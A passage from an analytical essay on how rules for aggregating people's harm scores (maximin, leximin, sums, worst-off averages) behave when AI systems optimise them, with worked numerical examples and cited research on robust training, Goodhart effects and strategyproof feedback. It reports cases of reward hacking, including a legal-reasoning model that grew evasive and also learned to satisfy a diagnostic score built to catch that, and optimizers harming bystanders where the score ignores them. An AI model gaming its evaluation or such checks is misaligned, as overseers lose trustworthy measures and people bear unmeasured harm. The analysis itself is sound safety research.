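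A designer could make leximin ignore small gaps, but pairwise comparisons can then form a cycle. With a tolerance of one point, harms of 60 and 0 beat 59 and 10, because 60 and 59 count as equal and 0 is less than 10. Harms of 59 and 10 beat 58 and 20 for the same reason. Yet 58 and 20 beat 60 and 0, because a gap of two points does count. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) instead defines approximate versions of leximin over the whole set of options, one of which responds only to significant gains. Another version always has a solution, but a solution found from noisy scores may not qualify on the true ones. A stricter version solves that problem, but sometimes no option satisfies it.

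Small errors can also build up when a computer finds the leximin option one step at a time. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, show that if each step falls short of the best possible value, the result can be far from the true leximin outcome, however small the shortfall. A fine enough tolerance prevents this when the options form a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces, like the possible divisions of the nursing hours earlier), but it can fail when the shape has curved sides. They also study the exponential rule, a single score that can stand in for leximin. As its curvature *k* rises, the two largest harms approach their leximin values quickly, at a rate of roughly ln *n* divided by *k*, but everybody else's harm can remain far too high even when *k* is very large.

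### What worst-case training learns from

Machine-learning researchers have encountered the same problem with prediction errors instead of harms. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst conditions it might face, often by concentrating on the groups or examples with the highest loss. Those examples include both people the model serves badly and people whose data are wrong.

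*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two kinds of worst-case training did worse than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model predicted worst, retrained it, and repeated the process until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining examples, worst-case training was stable and did well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, its performance fell sharply again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

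The flipped labels are the better evidence because they were certainly wrong. The 1,000 removed examples were just the hardest for the model, and some may have been accurate records of unusual people.

Worst-case training can also go wrong with accurate data, if some groups are harder to predict than others. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two data sources, which we can treat as groups. Every outcome in the first group is 0.1, while outcomes in the second are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the same number for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

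| Prediction | Loss in first group | Loss in second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Worst-case training gives 0.6, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.03 but raises the first group's by 0.21. Coin tosses that no model could predict account for 0.25 of the second group's loss. This hard prediction problem corresponds to the incurable patient in Arrow's medical example.

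More recent work tries to limit this weakness. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call sensitivity to outliers inherent to the approach. They give the first efficient method with proven guarantees when an adversary has corrupted some of the training data and conditions also change after training. Their bound on the error grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound. The proof covers generalised linear models, which are much simpler than the neural networks in current AI systems.

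### Capping, comparing and averaging

A designer can cap the scores, compare each person with what is achievable for that person, or average over a worst-off fraction. In the care example, each remedy frees most of the hours that maximin assigns to the hardest patient. The table assumes that the system can allocate fractions of an hour.

| Rule | Hours for the hardest patient | Her final harm |
|---|---|---|
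| Maximin or leximin | 1,000 | 60 |
| Sum | 1 | 70 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 2.5 | 66 |
| Leximin with scores capped at 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Maximin on harm above each person's achievable minimum | 0 | 80 |
| Average of the worst-off 1% | 20 | 61 |

Under every rule except the first, the other patients end at an average of about 45 instead of 50.

**Capping the scores** limits how much one person's score can count, whereas the cap on harm described earlier limits what the system may do to anyone. It helps a priority-weighted rule a great deal. Under the sum of fourth powers, a single score of 1,000 entered instead of 10 outweighs about 77,000 real harms of 60. With scores capped at 100, it outweighs fewer than eight. Capping helps maximin much less, since the false score can still be the highest under every option. People whose true harm is above the cap lose protection. With a cap of 60, the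 hardest patient counts as 60 with or without care, so leximin gives her no care.

Zhai and colleagues go further and discard a small share of the highest losses before concentrating on the next-highest. On CelebA, a set of photographs in which the model must identify blond hair, one version of this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 66% to 72%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. They chose the best version of each model using group labels, which a developer may not have. In another test, accuracy for the worst-served group peaked when they discarded 0.5% of the examples and fell when they discarded too many. Discarding harm scores is drastic, because if the rule drops the highest score among the 1,000 people, option A's only victim is no longer counted and it gets a perfect score of 0.

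**Comparing with what is achievable** is the repair described earlier for circular complaints. The rule subtracts from each person's harm the lowest harm that any available option gives that person, so a harm that nothing can change counts as 0. It ranks the four options D, A, B, C, the same order as under justifiability to each person. In the example with two predictions, it picks 0.3.

Minimizing the largest excess over the lowest achievable harm leaves people whose harm is severe and hard to treat without help. Suppose the patient who is hardest to treat can gain at most 20 points, while any other patient could gain 50 from ten hours of care. The rule gives her nothing, even though her first hour would do twice as much good as anybody else's. Agarwal and Zhang found another problem with this comparison. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, another has 0.51 and 0.4,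 and the lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4. The first model's largest excess is 0.5 and the second's is 0.51, so the rule picks the first. This lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 but leaves the second group's at 0.9 instead of 0.4. Plain worst-case training picks the second model, which is the better choice here.

The achievable level is itself an estimate, so it can also be wrong. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) trained medical models for groups of patients who had undergone different tests. They estimated the lowest loss each group could reach and minimised the largest excess over it, while also encouraging the sharing of what the model learned across groups. On US health survey data, arranged so that the achievable losses differed, their method's largest excess was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373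 for the other methods. On heart-disease data from four hospitals with no tests in common, it was 0.219, worse than the other methods' 0.178 to 0.201.

Konti and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the smallest hospitals were unreliable. They had subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, which lowered the estimate for a Swiss group of 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027 and made the group appear to have far more room for improvement. The sharing component may also have made the results worse.

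**Averaging over the worst-off fraction**, known in finance as conditional value at risk, ranks options by the mean harm to, say, the most harmed 1%, which is ten people out of 1,000. Option A scores 6 because the ten are its one victim and nine unharmed people. B scores 50.9, C 60 and D 13, so the order from best to worst is A, D, B, C, as under the sum rule.

Among a million people, the worst 1% is 10,000 people, so mistakenly entering 1,000 for someone whose harm is 50 raises that group's average by less than 0.1 points, though this is still about 100 times the effect on the average over everyone. Ordinary measurement errors also do not cancel completely. If all million people have the same true harm, the top 1% of scores are about 13 points too high on average, compared with 24 for the single highest score. People whose harm cannot be reduced may also still determine the worst 1%'s average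 if there are enough of them to fill the whole group.

Economists who study extreme poverty have similar reasons for averaging. Brookings' *How Poor are America's Poorest* (2016) warns that studying the poorest households means relying on the tail of a survey, where sampling error and bias are likely. Ravallion (2015), in *Are the poorest being reached?*, argues that simply taking the lowest consumption anyone reports would not be sensible. Ravallion (2016), in *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, instead estimates the lowest living standard from a weighted average over the poorest stratum.

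A lone victim loses out under this average. A's victim has a harm of 60 but adds only 6 points to the average when the worst 1% is ten people, and 0.006 when it is 10,000. A smaller fraction protects her better. But, as with Rawls's least advantaged group, D beats A only if the fraction is one or two people, and with so few people a single wrong score can again change the result. A designer therefore has to weigh concern about isolated severe harm, which favors a small fraction, against distrust of the scores, which favors a large one.

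Defining the worst-off group by comparison with everyone else brings back some of maximin's rigidity. Suppose the group is everyone worse off than average, and improvements for its members always come first. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that a ranking without cycles can then never prefer an option in which the lowest position is lower. A fixed percentage, such as the worst 1%, avoids that result because making the best-off people richer no longer adds anyone to the group. But harm to people outside the group then does not count until it is bad enough to put them in it.

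## Which harms does each rule ignore, and how does an optimizer use that?

Most AI systems have a task as well as a harm score, so they can improve task performance by causing any harm that the harm score leaves out. An optimizer is any process, such as training or planning, that searches for the option with the best overall score. Suppose the overall score is task reward minus the largest harm to any one person, and the system starts at option A, where one person suffers 60 points of harm and the other 999 suffer none. Each point of harm to any of the 999 adds 0.0005 units of task reward, perhaps because the system saves time by taking less care.

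Raising one bystander's harm from 0 to 1 adds 0.0005 units of reward and leaves the largest harm at 60, so the score improves. The same is true of every further point up to 60, and of the other 998 bystanders. The optimizer therefore moves from A to C, which gains about 30 units of reward and adds 59,940 points of harm without any penalty. It would make the same move if each point added only a millionth of a unit of reward. Under the sum rule, each point of harm would subtract 1 from the score and add 0.0005, so the optimizer would stay at A.

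Once each bystander's harm reaches 60, it equals the worst-off person's. Another point of harm then raises the largest harm by 1, whether it is added to one bystander or to all of them. With 999 bystanders, adding a point to each earns only 0.4995 in extra reward, so the optimizer stops at 60. With more than 2,000, the extra reward would exceed 1 and the optimizer would keep going. The maximin penalty is the same however many people are harmed, while the reward grows with their number. Dividing the reward by the number of people would prevent the harm beyond 60, though not the move from A to C.

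The amount of harm that maximin ignores also depends on how badly off the worst-off person is. If a 1,001st person has a harm of 100 that nothing can change, everyone else's harm can rise to 100 without affecting the result, so maximin ignores 99,940 points of added harm. A single mistaken score of 1,000 would make it ignore every harm below that level.

### The slope of a maximum

Training usually uses slopes, which measure how much the score would change if each quantity changed slightly. Boyd explains in *Subgradients*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that only the terms equal to a maximum contribute to its slope. In option A, the slope is therefore 1 for the worst-off person's harm and 0 for everyone else's, and it would still be 0 for a bystander whose harm was 59.9.

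In option C, all 1,000 people tie, and any set of weights on them that adds up to 1 is a valid slope. C is hard to leave because an algorithm that helps only one of the tied people leaves the other 999 at 60, so the maximum doesn't change. Boyd warns that a step against a valid slope can even make such a function worse. Many small steps eventually work on well-behaved (convex) problems, because each one brings the system closer to the best point. But a designer who checks the score after each step could easily conclude that helping people achieves nothing.

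Maximin can also be written as finding the lowest cap that everyone's harm can fit under. In this form, anyone whose harm is below the cap has a weight of zero. The same is true of fixed caps.

### Caps, floors and the cut-off at zero

If a system maximises task reward subject only to a cap on each person's harm, harm below the cap does not count against an option. A cap of 60, for example, allows option C. The optimizer raises each person's harm until it reaches the cap or until more harm would bring no more reward. Optimizers therefore tend to settle at or just under the cap, and a limit that the designer meant for rare bad cases becomes the normal outcome.

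Measurement errors make this worse. Suppose the cap is 30 and the optimizer brings all 1,000 measured scores to exactly 30. If the errors are independent of the scores and equally likely to be positive or negative, about 500 people are really above the cap. Tests on an earlier version of the system, when few people were near the cap, would not have revealed the problem. The simplest threshold rule avoids the flat region by minimizing total harm among the options that keep everyone at or below the cap, because every point of harm below the cap still adds to the total.

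A floor creates a flat region among the smallest harms, where adding harm doesn't change the score. With a floor of 10, the optimizer can raise each bystander's harm in option A from 0 to 10, adding 9,990 points in total, without changing the option's score. If the system scores its actions separately, it can also harm the same person by 9 points ten times without recording any harm. Chen and Hooker showed that Hooker and Williams's rule also has a flat region, just below the largest harm.

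Some harm scores stay the same over a range of wellbeing levels, so every aggregation rule that uses them, including the sum, ignores changes within that range. The formula of Beckers and colleagues never goes below zero, so if a person's wellbeing is 90 and her default is 50, the system can take away 40 points before her harm score rises. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe the same cut-off in measures of how far a system has violated a safety constraint, which stop at zero when there is no violation. They also object to a thresholded version of leximin because it gives no value to improvements beyond the threshold, and they prefer rules whose priorities change gradually.

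Even a gradual rule can almost ignore small harms. A power rule with *p* above 1 has a slope of zero at zero harm, so the first small harm to an unharmed person adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose we scale the rule so that a single harm of 60 has a penalty of 60 for every *p*, and keep the reward of 0.0005 per point of harm. The optimizer then raises each bystander's harm until the penalty for one more point equals that reward.

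| Rule | Harm to each of the 999 after optimization |
|---|---|
| Sum (*p* = 1) | 0 |
| Power, *p* = 2 | 0.015 |
| Power, *p* = 4 | 3 |
| Power, *p* = 10 | 20 |
| Power, *p* = 42 | 45 |
| Maximin | 60 |

At *p* = 4, where the rule just begins to prefer D to A, the bystanders end with a total of about 3,000 points of harm. That is far better than C, but comparing the four options would not reveal this side effect. One of the functions Smith and colleagues tested squares the safety violation and leaves the task reward linear. They point out that the system will accept a slight violation for a large enough gain on the task.

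*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective with a similar property. An AI system would increase people's power, measured roughly by how many goals each person can reliably reach, with extra weight for people who have little. In the paper's preferred version, a person who can reach *X* goals with certainty adds a penalty of 1/*X*. This strongly protects a person's last choice between two goals, because no gain to others who already have such a choice can compensate for its loss. But moving one person from 2 reachable goals to 3 also offsets the harm of 166 people each dropping from 1,000 to 500. Someone who cares mainly about the powerless may accept that, but the objective rewards an optimizer for finding such trades.

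*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example of a trained model exploiting a gap in its score. The model did legal reasoning, and its score rewarded surface features and had no penalty for declining to commit to an answer. Its answers became more non-committal with training. On 84 cases kept out of training, its score rose but the true quality of its answers did not. The model also learned to satisfy a diagnostic score that the researchers had designed to catch this behaviour.

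### Are the bystanders like omitted attributes?

The best-known theorem about incomplete objectives comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values, and gives an AI agent a fixed objective that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so increasing one can require reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

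Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent's optimization converges, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and improve its score. They call this unsurprising and note that the outcome may not be bad, since an attribute's lowest level may be tolerable.

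The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss can exceed any limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Subject to some technical conditions, the first requirement holds if each further increase in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but whose objective includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers include.

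The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records doubts about how well the results apply to current systems and how transparent the conditions are. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) summarised the theorem in simpler terms, writing that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

Maximin can be compared with these theorems by treating each person's wellbeing as an attribute. In option A, the harm part of the objective responds to only one of 1,000 attributes, so the system can lower the other 999 to gain task reward, much as in the first theorem's proof. But an omitted attribute falls to its own lowest level, whereas a bystander's wellbeing falls only to that of the worst-off person and then begins to affect the objective. With the largest harm fixed at 60, the loss cannot exceed 59,940 points, so the second theorem's unlimited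 losses do not follow. Maximin also doesn't meet the theorems' assumption that the objective improves whenever any included attribute improves, because it includes everyone but usually responds to only one person.

The bystanders are therefore omitted only while they are better off than the worst-off person. This protects them, but only weakly if the worst-off person is at 100 or if the crowd is large enough that the optimizer gains by raising the maximum. People with no harm score and kinds of harm that the scores don't measure fit the theorem more closely, and changing the aggregation rule doesn't help with either.

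A newer result predicts neglect rather than total loss. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, between 0 and 1, and the rest follows what the designer wants. An unmeasured dimension keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, so the agent puts too little effort into it.

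Suppose two people matter equally, the score covers only the first, and the benefit to each person is the square root of the effort spent on them. If λ is 0.9, their effective weights are 1 and 0.1. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the first person gets about 99% of it instead of half. Wang and Huang note that the neglect is milder when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one. Making a product safer for its most vulnerable user might also make it safer for others.

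Wang and Huang also argue that any single overall score controls only one direction. I think this goes too far, because total harm is a single number and still rises whenever anybody's harm rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that one number can represent the required ranking perfectly. Problems arise when the number omits something or gets it wrong and the optimizer can exploit the error. Maximin omits the bystanders' harm by design, so better measurement cannot fix the omission.

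### Why early tests can look good

A flawed objective often works well at first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that high scores tend to reflect real quality early in training, but strong optimization pushes a model towards unusual outputs that its evaluator has rarely seen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance on a stronger reward model used as the standard. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with the simpler method of generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

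The harm from optimizing a measured goal depends partly on the error, which is the difference between the measured goal and the true one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the error. If they are more common in the true goal, selecting for a high measured score keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

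Early improvements can similarly hide maximin's flat region. A system that starts out making careless mistakes can lower the largest harm by fixing them, which often helps everybody. Once the easy fixes run out, harming the bystanders may be the easiest way left to raise the score. A test that tracks only the largest harm will miss this, so testers need to look at the whole list of harms.

### Four remedies on the example

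The simplest remedy is to add a small multiple *ε* of the total harm to the largest harm. Option A then has a penalty of 60 + 60*ε* and option B has a penalty of 59 + 50,009*ε*, so B ranks above A only while *ε* is below about 0.00002. Below that value, the total acts only as a tie-breaker. It ranks A above C, but the optimizer still moves to C because each point of harm to a bystander adds less than 0.00002 to the penalty and brings a gain of 0.0005, at least 25 times as much. The designer could multiply the whole harm term by more than 25, but the system would then also accept much less extra harm to the worst-off person for the sake of its task.

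An *ε* above 0.0005 stops the optimizer from harming the bystanders and ranks A above B. D stays ahead of A until *ε* reaches about 0.002, so between those two values the order is D, A, B, C. This is a good result, but the added sum is no longer just a tie-breaker. The rule has become the mix of largest harm and average harm described earlier, with between a third and two thirds of the weight on the average. The result also depends on the reward. If each point of harm brought a reward of 0.003, any *ε* large enough to protect the bystanders would rank A above D.

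Leximin has no flat region, because any extra harm to a bystander makes the list worse if everyone else's harm stays the same. Suppose the system uses leximin to choose among options that earn at least 10 units of reward. If harming bystanders is the only way to earn that reward, the system must cause 20,000 points of harm, which leximin spreads evenly at about 20 points each. The system then stops, whereas maximin would let it continue up to 60 points each. But leximin still accepts trades like the move from A to B, and a more capable optimizer will find more of them.

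The third remedy replaces the maximum with a smoothed maximum,

(1/*b*) × log(e^(*bh*₁) + … + e^(*bh*ₙ)),

where *b* sets how closely it follows the true maximum. It ranks options in the same order as the exponential rule, but it is measured in the same units as the harms. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) uses a version that averages the exponentials instead of adding them. That version approaches the ordinary average as *b* approaches 0 and the maximum as *b* grows. For a fixed number of people, it differs from the formula above only by a constant, so both give the same slopes.

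With *b* = 1, the rule distinguishes option A, which scores 60.0, from option C, which scores 66.9, but almost all of the difference comes from the last few points of harm. An unharmed bystander in option A has a weight of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Raising all 999 bystanders to a harm of 19 leaves the score at exactly 60 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. With a reward of 0.0005 per point, the optimizer keeps raising the harm until each bystander is at about 53.

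A smaller *b* spreads the weight more widely. At *b* = 0.1, an unharmed bystander has a weight of about 0.0007, which is enough to prevent any harm at this reward, but the rule ranks A above D. At *b* = 0.14, it ranks D above A, but the optimizer raises each bystander's harm to about 11. No value of *b* both ranks D above A and fully protects the bystanders here, although the added sum can do both. Simulated agents with related soft versions of maximin have produced mixed results, which a later section covers.

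The last remedy keeps the objective and limits how hard the system optimizes it. A common method penalises the system for departing from a safe starting behaviour. In one version, the system multiplies the starting probability of each option by e^(*λ* × score), where *λ* now stands for optimization pressure, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting behaviour picks A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, and C scores about 30 units higher than A because of the reward. The system then picks C 1.3% of the time at *λ* = 0.01, 17% at *λ* = 0.1 and 99% at *λ* = 0.3. A harmless option with the same score as C would gain by the same factor, so the limit restrains useful work as much as exploitation, and the safety comes from the starting behaviour.

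Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless that objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing about outcomes outside its own cluster. This is a strong assumption, since someone who knows that one outcome is bad can infer a good deal about similar ones. They also prove "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, even a little information allows some objective, pursued with some positive amount of optimization pressure, to do better than the starting behaviour. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is right, and they acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities also limits its usefulness.

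Designers usually measure the departure from the starting behaviour with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of options before and after optimization. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that if very large rewards are common enough under the starting behaviour, the expected reward can grow without limit even while the KL divergence stays tiny. The paper's alternative, Rényi divergence, prevents this under stated conditions. In the example, the harm term can never add to the score, so any very large rewards would have to come from the task reward.

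Heitzig and Potham also limit optimization, and cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as a reason. Their system chooses better actions more often but never rules out the others. At the setting in their experiment, halving the loss it assigns to an action makes the system 32 times as likely to choose that action, so errors in the assigned losses can still strongly affect its choices.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limiting what the agent may change, or how fast. If the agent must hold constant every attribute omitted from its objective, gains in the objective are real gains. In the example, such a rule would exclude B and C, but also D, which adds 10 points of harm for each of the 999. In the other approach, a person regularly updates the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. If the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, this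 guarantees improvement until the attributes that matter most are all equally important. If the agent may waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

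## What do these rules give people, and the AI itself, an incentive to do?

People can also respond to an objective that counts harms to them, by changing how they live or what they report. Under maximin, help goes to the worst-off person, so people have an incentive to be the worst off or to appear to be.

Suppose a support system has 10 hours of help to divide between two people with harms of 20 and 16, and each hour removes one point. Maximin gives the first person 7 hours and the second 3, which leaves both at 13. If the second person claims a harm of 20, each gets 5 hours and her true harm ends at 11 instead of 13. Maximin also weakens the incentive to reduce one's own harm. If the second person reports honestly but the first lowers her own harm from 20 to 16 before the system acts, the first gets 5 hours instead of 7 and ends at 11, so she keeps only 2 of the 4 points she gained. When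 the system brings 1,000 people to the same level, each person keeps only a thousandth of any reduction she makes in her own harm, but gains almost a full point for every point she exaggerates.

The sum rule, by contrast, sends help wherever help reduces harm most, so a person gains by exaggerating how much she would benefit, however well off she is.

### Leben's collision algorithm

The best-known proposal to build maximin into a machine is Leben's (2017) *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, which deals with car crashes. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would accept from a fair bargaining position. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin.

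Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, and their chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The algorithm picks the action whose lowest chance of survival is higher. That chance is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so the car brakes and hits the four pedestrians.

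The algorithm brakes, although braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. If we exchange the two survival chances, so that the pedestrians have a 0.01 chance and the passenger 0.05, it swerves. A difference of four percentage points in a crash estimate therefore determines whether the car hits one person or four. The sum rule swerves in both cases.

When two actions tie, the algorithm removes the tied value and compares the next lowest, and if nothing is left to compare it chooses at random. This differs from leximin if the algorithm removes every copy of the tied value at once, as Philosophical Disquisitions describes. Suppose a car must hit either one person or four others, and each of the five has a 0.05 chance of survival if hit and 0.99 if not. With every 0.05 removed, only chances of 0.99 remain for both actions, so the car picks at random. Leximin removes one copy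 at a time, so the car would swerve to hit the one person.

The algorithm also gives people a reason to go without protection. Suppose a better airbag raises the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The car now swerves, because 0.06 is higher than the pedestrians' 0.05, and the passenger's overall chance of survival drops from 0.99 to 0.06. Because the car makes the estimates itself, a manufacturer that sells to passengers would also have a reason to program it to underestimate their chances.

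An essay in Zócalo Public Square raises the same worry about motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths by 22–42% according to the US road safety agency. If a car must hit one of two riders, the one wearing a helmet is more likely to survive. The motorcyclist who wrote the essay might stop wearing a helmet if cars aimed at riders who had one. The sum rule has the same fault when the choice is between one person and another. Maximin goes further, because it can send the car into a crowd of any size to avoid one unprotected person.

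Philosophical Disquisitions' summary of Leben's article gives the reply that such dilemmas are rare and that precautions help everywhere else. The reply holds for cars. With the airbag, the passenger loses 0.93 in the dilemma and gains 0.05 in an ordinary crash into a wall, so it is worth having if such crashes are at least 19 times as common as the dilemma, which they surely are. The reply doesn't apply to a system that allocates care or benefits, where people compete for help in almost every decision.

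*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) argues that we have reason to reject Leben's account of how a car should distribute unavoidable risks. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) explains why a bad rule is still bad even if such cases are rare. It compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps to explain real gases although no ideal gas exists. Similarly, a case that never occurs can still show which features of an action matter morally. So rarity does not answer the objection that the car hits four people to spare one, though it is a good answer to the worry about airbags.

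Leben responds to that objection that someone who didn't know which of the five she would be might prefer maximin, and that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes give counterintuitive results. The second point is true, but it is an equally good defence of the sum rule.

### When does lying pay?

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Leximin has this property in some settings. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018) designed a way for a California school district to share unused classrooms among charter schools. Each school states how many rooms it needs and which sites it would accept. A school benefits only if it gets all its rooms at one of those sites. Their lottery applies leximin to the schools' chances of getting their rooms. They prove that no group of schools can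 improve every member's chances by lying.

The proof requires outcomes that can be mixed by lottery, and a condition that Kurokawa and colleagues call optimal utilization. The lottery never gives a school rooms that the school says it can't use. If a school lies, whatever it receives is therefore at least as useful according to its report as it is in fact, so the school can't win priority by seeming worse served than it is. Harm scores don't meet this condition, as in the support example, where the second person ended with a true harm of 11 but her report put it at 15.

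Even for the classrooms, the guarantee covers only groups in which every liar wants to gain. In one example with nine schools, a school that asks for three rooms when it needs two keeps its own chance at 1/4 but raises another school's from 1/2 to 5/8. Three other schools' chances fall from 5/12 to 1/3. A school could tell this lie to help a friend without hurting itself.

The protection against lying groups seems to come more from the all-or-nothing preferences, where each person either wants an item or does not, than from leximin. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) shows that with such preferences, groups also can't gain by lying under the Nash product, a form of priority weighting. It notes that when people can value items to different degrees, no rule can combine truthfulness, fairness and efficiency.

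Raters who give feedback for training AI systems express degrees of preference, and they have reasons to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that maximises the reward of the least satisfied rater. The model can adopt behaviour *a* or behaviour *b*.

| | Behaviour *a* | Behaviour *b* |
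|---|---|---|
| First rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First rater's false report | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the lowest reward is 0.5 under *a* and 0.375 under *b*, so the model adopts *a*. If the first rater claims that *a* is worth nothing to her, the lowest reward under *a* becomes 0 and the model adopts *b*. Her true reward rises to 0.75 and the second rater's falls to 0.375. Leximin would make the same switch because the lowest rewards are not tied.

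### How far can one lie move the result?

Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 100, and one of the 999 bystanders in the running example claims that option D would harm her by 100, when it would really harm her by 10. She prefers option A, which would leave her unharmed.

| Rule | D's score if she is honest | D's score if she claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,030 | 10,120 |
| Sum of squares | 101,500 | 111,400 |
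| Sum of fourth powers | 12.55 million | 112.54 million |
| Maximin | 40 | 100 |

The lie adds less than 1% to the total and about 10% to the sum of squares, but it multiplies the sum of fourth powers by nine. Under maximin, only her claim counts. She doesn't need to claim 100, because any claim above 60 makes maximin switch from D to A. At *p* = 4, where D was only narrowly ahead, a claim of 26 is enough.

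The victim has the opposite motive, because she prefers D. To get D chosen, she would have to claim a harm under A of more than 10,030 with the sum rule, about 319 with the sum of squares, or about 102 with the sum of cubes. Capping the scale at 100 blocks all three lies, but not the bystander's lie under maximin or at *p* = 4.

A limited scale does not always protect the sum rule, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can destroy almost all the value that a total-reward method would otherwise achieve, even when the strength of reported preferences is capped. In their example, the honest raters each have a weak stake in the good option, and the liar claims the strongest preference the scale allows. With harm scores, 999 honest reports of 0.1 add up to 99.9, and one false report of 100 outweighs them. The sum is fragile when a large number of honest people each have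 very little at stake, and becomes more robust as their stakes grow.

Removing raters' incentive to lie can greatly reduce their total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by lying, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case, where *k* is the number of raters. The reason is a classic voting theorem, which shows that with at least three options, a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, confine itself to a fixed pair of options, or choose at random among rules of those two kinds. The total can be low because the fixed voter may disagree with everyone else, or the fixed pair may leave out the option everyone likes.

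To discourage raters from exaggerating, one method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of the model's behaviour, then uses the median weight for each feature. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher weight. This works only if the system can vary the features independently, and even then noisy estimates leave a small gain from lying. Collecting four times as many comparisons from a rater halves the upper bound on that gain.

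A safety objective that used the median harm score would give no weight to the victim's harm under option A, because 999 of the 1,000 people are unharmed and the median is therefore 0. But if an objective relies on reports that nobody can check, letting one honest victim change its choice would also let one liar change it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reported similar results in 2026. Under ordinary pooled training, a rater who mildly prefers one response, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, does better by choosing it every time. More exaggeration always helps the rater, so no particular lie is optimal. But if all raters already choose the response they prefer every time, nobody can exaggerate the strength of their preference, and pooled training becomes strategyproof.

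The drawback is that a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking a rater at random and following her choices, which pooled training matches on average, can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely and the majority cares slightly the other way. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems, where that pattern did not arise. It does arise in the transmitter room, where Jones cares intensely, a million viewers each care slightly the other way, and a rater drawn at random would almost certainly be a viewer.

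### Doing nothing

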